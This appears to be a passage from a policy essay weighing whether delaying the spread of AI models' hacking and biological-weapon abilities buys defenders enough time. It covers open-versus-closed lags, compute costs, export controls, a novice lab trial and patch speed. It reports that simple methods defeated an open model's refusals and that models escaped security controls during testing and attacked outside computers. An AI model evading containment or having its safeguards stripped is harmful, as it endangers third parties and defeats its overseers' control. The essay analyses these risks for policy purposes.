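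AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of August, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 had come close. On a test of building attacks against the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about open models, but CAISI's tests broadly agreed. GLM-5.3 did less well on Irregular's more realistic scenarios, completing only three of 13, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

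AISI also warned against applying its figures to other abilities, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for help with biological weapons. The nearest public evidence is a set of scores that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Chinese news report from IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reproduces them. On BioMysteryBench, a test of biological research problems, the open models scored from 79.6% to 80.6% and the closed models from 78.9% to 81.9%, so there was practically no lag. But solving research problems on a computer differs from guiding someone through laboratory work, and scores this close may only mean that the test has become too easy to separate the models.

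### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner's argument against permanent nonproliferation rests on her assumption that a given capability soon gets much cheaper once somebody has built it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a fall of about 65% a year, close to the two thirds in the earlier invented example.

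Small differences in that rate have large effects within a few years. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the price of computing stays the same. After three years, matching it would cost about $4.4 million at the central estimate, $680,000 at the fast end of the range and $17 million at the slow end. A government might hope to watch everyone who could spend $17 million on training, but it would have much more trouble watching everyone who could spend $680,000.

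The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Cottier and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of about 50. The steepest falls were recent, so they may not last.

Savings varied similarly in AISI's hacking tests, on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, about 2.5 times less. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

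These figures differ partly because Ho and colleagues counted computing power, while AISI used advertised prices, which reflect the profit a company wants or the loss it will accept to win customers. AISI's method also favors easy tasks because it excludes any task that either model sometimes failed. The cost of the hardest steps in an attack may fall more slowly than the cost of steps that models already do reliably.

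Which figure matters for terrorism depends on whether companies release capable models. While they do, an attacker pays nothing for training and only has to run the model. If they stopped, he would have to train or steal one, and the relevant figure would be the slower decline in training cost.

Running a model can also be expensive. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, so hardly anyone could run it at home. People can still rent the hardware or buy access from a hosting company. The host could in principle check its customers, as DNA companies do, so computing power could be a point of control over a model's use as well as its training.

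### What developers withheld in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. It gave access to selected organizations that maintain important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people who work for or with Anthropic, reports that these organizations had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws by September. OpenAI adopted a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra that month, limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

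AI companies have relied mainly on filters to prevent biological misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Unlike a license requirement, filters leave most biologists free to use the model, though they sometimes block legitimate work.

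An open model comes with none of these safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's built-in refusals in most of their tests but failed against Claude. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals appeared online within days of its release.

Z.ai had foreseen some of the risk, and in August it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay let Z.ai's security partners fix some flaws before everyone had the model, but it added little to a lag of several months.

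Other Chinese companies went further that autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. In October China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft would also allow limits on overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading."

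Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which made the model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but still better than GLM-5.3, the open model that had alarmed Anthropic in September. Moonshot published the weights in early November. On the company's own difficult test, the released model solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GLM-5.3, whose developer had removed nothing comparable, solved 57.1% of the same problems three months after its release. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot's restricted model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important hacking benchmark.

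Restraint by one developer also does little if another publishes a similarly capable model. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the restricted Kimi. So the voluntary limits of 2026 probably delayed the spread of hacking ability by weeks, or at most a few months.

Supporters of denial still have a reasonable argument. Open models trail the frontier by four months because a handful of companies, most of them in China, train models near the frontier and then give them away. Governments could change that, whereas they can't change the 0.7% share of U-235 in mined uranium. If Beijing made the companies stop, the next open model of that quality might have to come from a smaller developer, and the wait could be much longer. Toner's point about falling costs implies that such a developer would eventually appear. But the wait would depend on how fast training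 costs fall, and they have halved roughly every eight months, so a government would gain something closer to years than weeks. China's draft rule was still a proposal in November, and the White House's voluntary review of new models for hacking risk reportedly left out open ones (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China. Nvidia, the main supplier, designed slower versions that complied with the rules, and the department banned their sale to China a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 of the slower chips.

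Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is a problem because an IAEA inspector who couldn't tell whether a country had 10,000 or 300,000 centrifuges would have no useful account to check.

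US export policy also changed. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it reversed the decision. That December the president said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Meanwhile, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of these chips.

The controls did hinder Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the embargo on chips, not money. Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for millions of users. But the effect on the lag is hard to see. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag hardly changed between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been if the chips had been freely available.

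The nuclear comparison therefore holds only partly for the most capable models. Only a few companies train them, and AISI has consistently found that the most capable models are closed. In November the gap was still wide on some of Moonshot's tests, such as ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100 and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7. But nuclear controls kept most countries from a bomb for decades, whereas chip controls have left China's best developers some months behind.

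A developer's early knowledge of a dangerous ability is useful only if the developer can contain the model. Ding and Anderson describe how, in the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that models had got past security controls during testing and attacked other organizations' computers. No terrorist was involved, but uranium vaults have to meet a higher standard than that.

### The laboratory trial with novices

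*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a model's advice can make up for missing laboratory skill. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks modeled on the way scientists rebuild a virus.

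Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). AI gave no visible advantage on this result, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a large effect. By a standard approximation, its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by almost four fifths to AI nearly tripling it. If AI doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would miss the difference about three times in four.

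The separate tasks give a little more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a result just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly with single steps without getting many more novices through the whole sequence.

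Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect this result. But about one novice in 17 completed the core sequence, with or without AI, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop everyone. The trial also does not show how AI affects people with some training. A biology graduate who already knows how to grow cells might gain more from a model's advice on the difficult steps, or might need it less.

The other limit is that the models dated from the middle of 2025, and several generations have followed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that models had passed its PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and by then beat them by up to 60%. It also reported that models were getting better at helping with laboratory work in real time, which is closer to what the novices lacked.

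Developers have expressed more concern about their newer models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' biological ability would "soon" be enough to do harm. These companies know their models better than outsiders do, but they are also advertising them, and warning that a model is dangerous implies that it is powerful. Their tests mostly use written questions and plans. In 2025 Anthropic found that people planning a biological attack as an exercise scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, while the novices in that summer's laboratory study benefited far less from the models they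 had.

No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so officials have older evidence that models helped little and newer claims of danger that nobody has tested in a laboratory. A second trial would cost little compared with the $2.9 billion that ASPR's three countermeasure budget lines receive each year.

### A four-month lag and an 11-month vaccine

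Suppose, pessimistically, that a leading model gains the ability on January 1 to guide a novice through an attack with a new virus. If open models trail by four months, anyone could get the same help on May 1. A vaccine project that started on January 1 and moved as fast as the Covid-19 work, the fastest on record, would get its first authorization at the beginning of December, so the public would be exposed for seven months.

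The table repeats the calculation for other preparation times and for the longest of the recent estimates, eight months.

| Countermeasure | Months needed | Months exposed at a 4-month lag | Months exposed at an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days (a goal nobody has met) | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| First Covid-19 vaccine authorized | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Covid-19 vaccine open to every American adult | 15 | 11 | 7 |
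| Biodefense vaccine, Koblentz's 2003 estimate | 96 to 120 | 92 to 116 | 88 to 112 |

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes an attack happens as soon as a capable open model arrives. An attacker would still have to get the material, set up a laboratory and complete work that 94% of the novices in the trial did not finish. Each month this takes shortens the period of exposure.

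Scientists can't design a vaccine during the lag between closed and open models, because they don't yet know which virus an attacker will make. They need its genetic sequence, which would become available only after people fell ill. A vaccine made to order would then arrive 11 months after the outbreak began, however long the lag had been. Slowing the model's spread by six months would postpone the outbreak by about six months, but it would not shorten the wait for a vaccine.

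Early warning is therefore most useful for preparations that don't depend on the particular germ, such as mask stockpiles, broad-spectrum drugs and DNA screening. Some of these are also slow. November's US DNA screening rule, for example, will take about as long to phase in as the first Covid-19 vaccines took to develop.

The gap could be closed by restricting models for longer or by producing the countermeasure faster, but both are difficult. To cover 11 months through restriction alone, governments would have to stretch a four-month lag almost threefold, and nothing developers did in 2026 came close. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, adopted the 100-day goal in 2021. Meeting it would save more than seven months, but that depends on advance work on related viruses and on fast methods such as mRNA, and the United States cut back its mRNA work in 2025.

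For biological threats, this evidence gives a limited reason to restrict models. Filters on closed models place little burden on ordinary users, so they are probably worth having even if they only delay the spread of dangerous AI. The trial suggests that a lack of materials and skill still stops most novices, which makes controlling materials more valuable. Neither filters nor control of materials is a good substitute for preparing before anyone knows which germ to prepare for.

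### Whether software fixes come fast enough

Software defenders can act in less than 11 months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its own improved methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. Firefox's developers had more than four months to use this ability before open models came close to it.

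A security fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the corrected browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day each Firefox version was released. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

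The experiment had limits. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test setup that an amateur would not have. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

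Their advice is to release fixes faster or keep them private until the update is ready. Both browsers already update every week, which was too slow against an attack that took half a day to build. But a company can close a gap of a few days by changing how it publishes its code, without a scientific advance, a clinical trial or knowledge of who will attack.

That makes hacking the threat where denial looks least promising and fast repair looks most promising, at least for companies like Mozilla. Open models also help defenders who lack access to the withheld ones. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web. But hackers benefit too, and in October the security company CrowdStrike reported that they had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

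The outlook is worse for organizations that can't update quickly. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A head start of four or five months is about as inadequate for a hospital with old equipment as it would be for a vaccine developer. The hospital's practical defenses are keeping old machines off the internet and having backups ready, and it can start on both without waiting for the next AI model.
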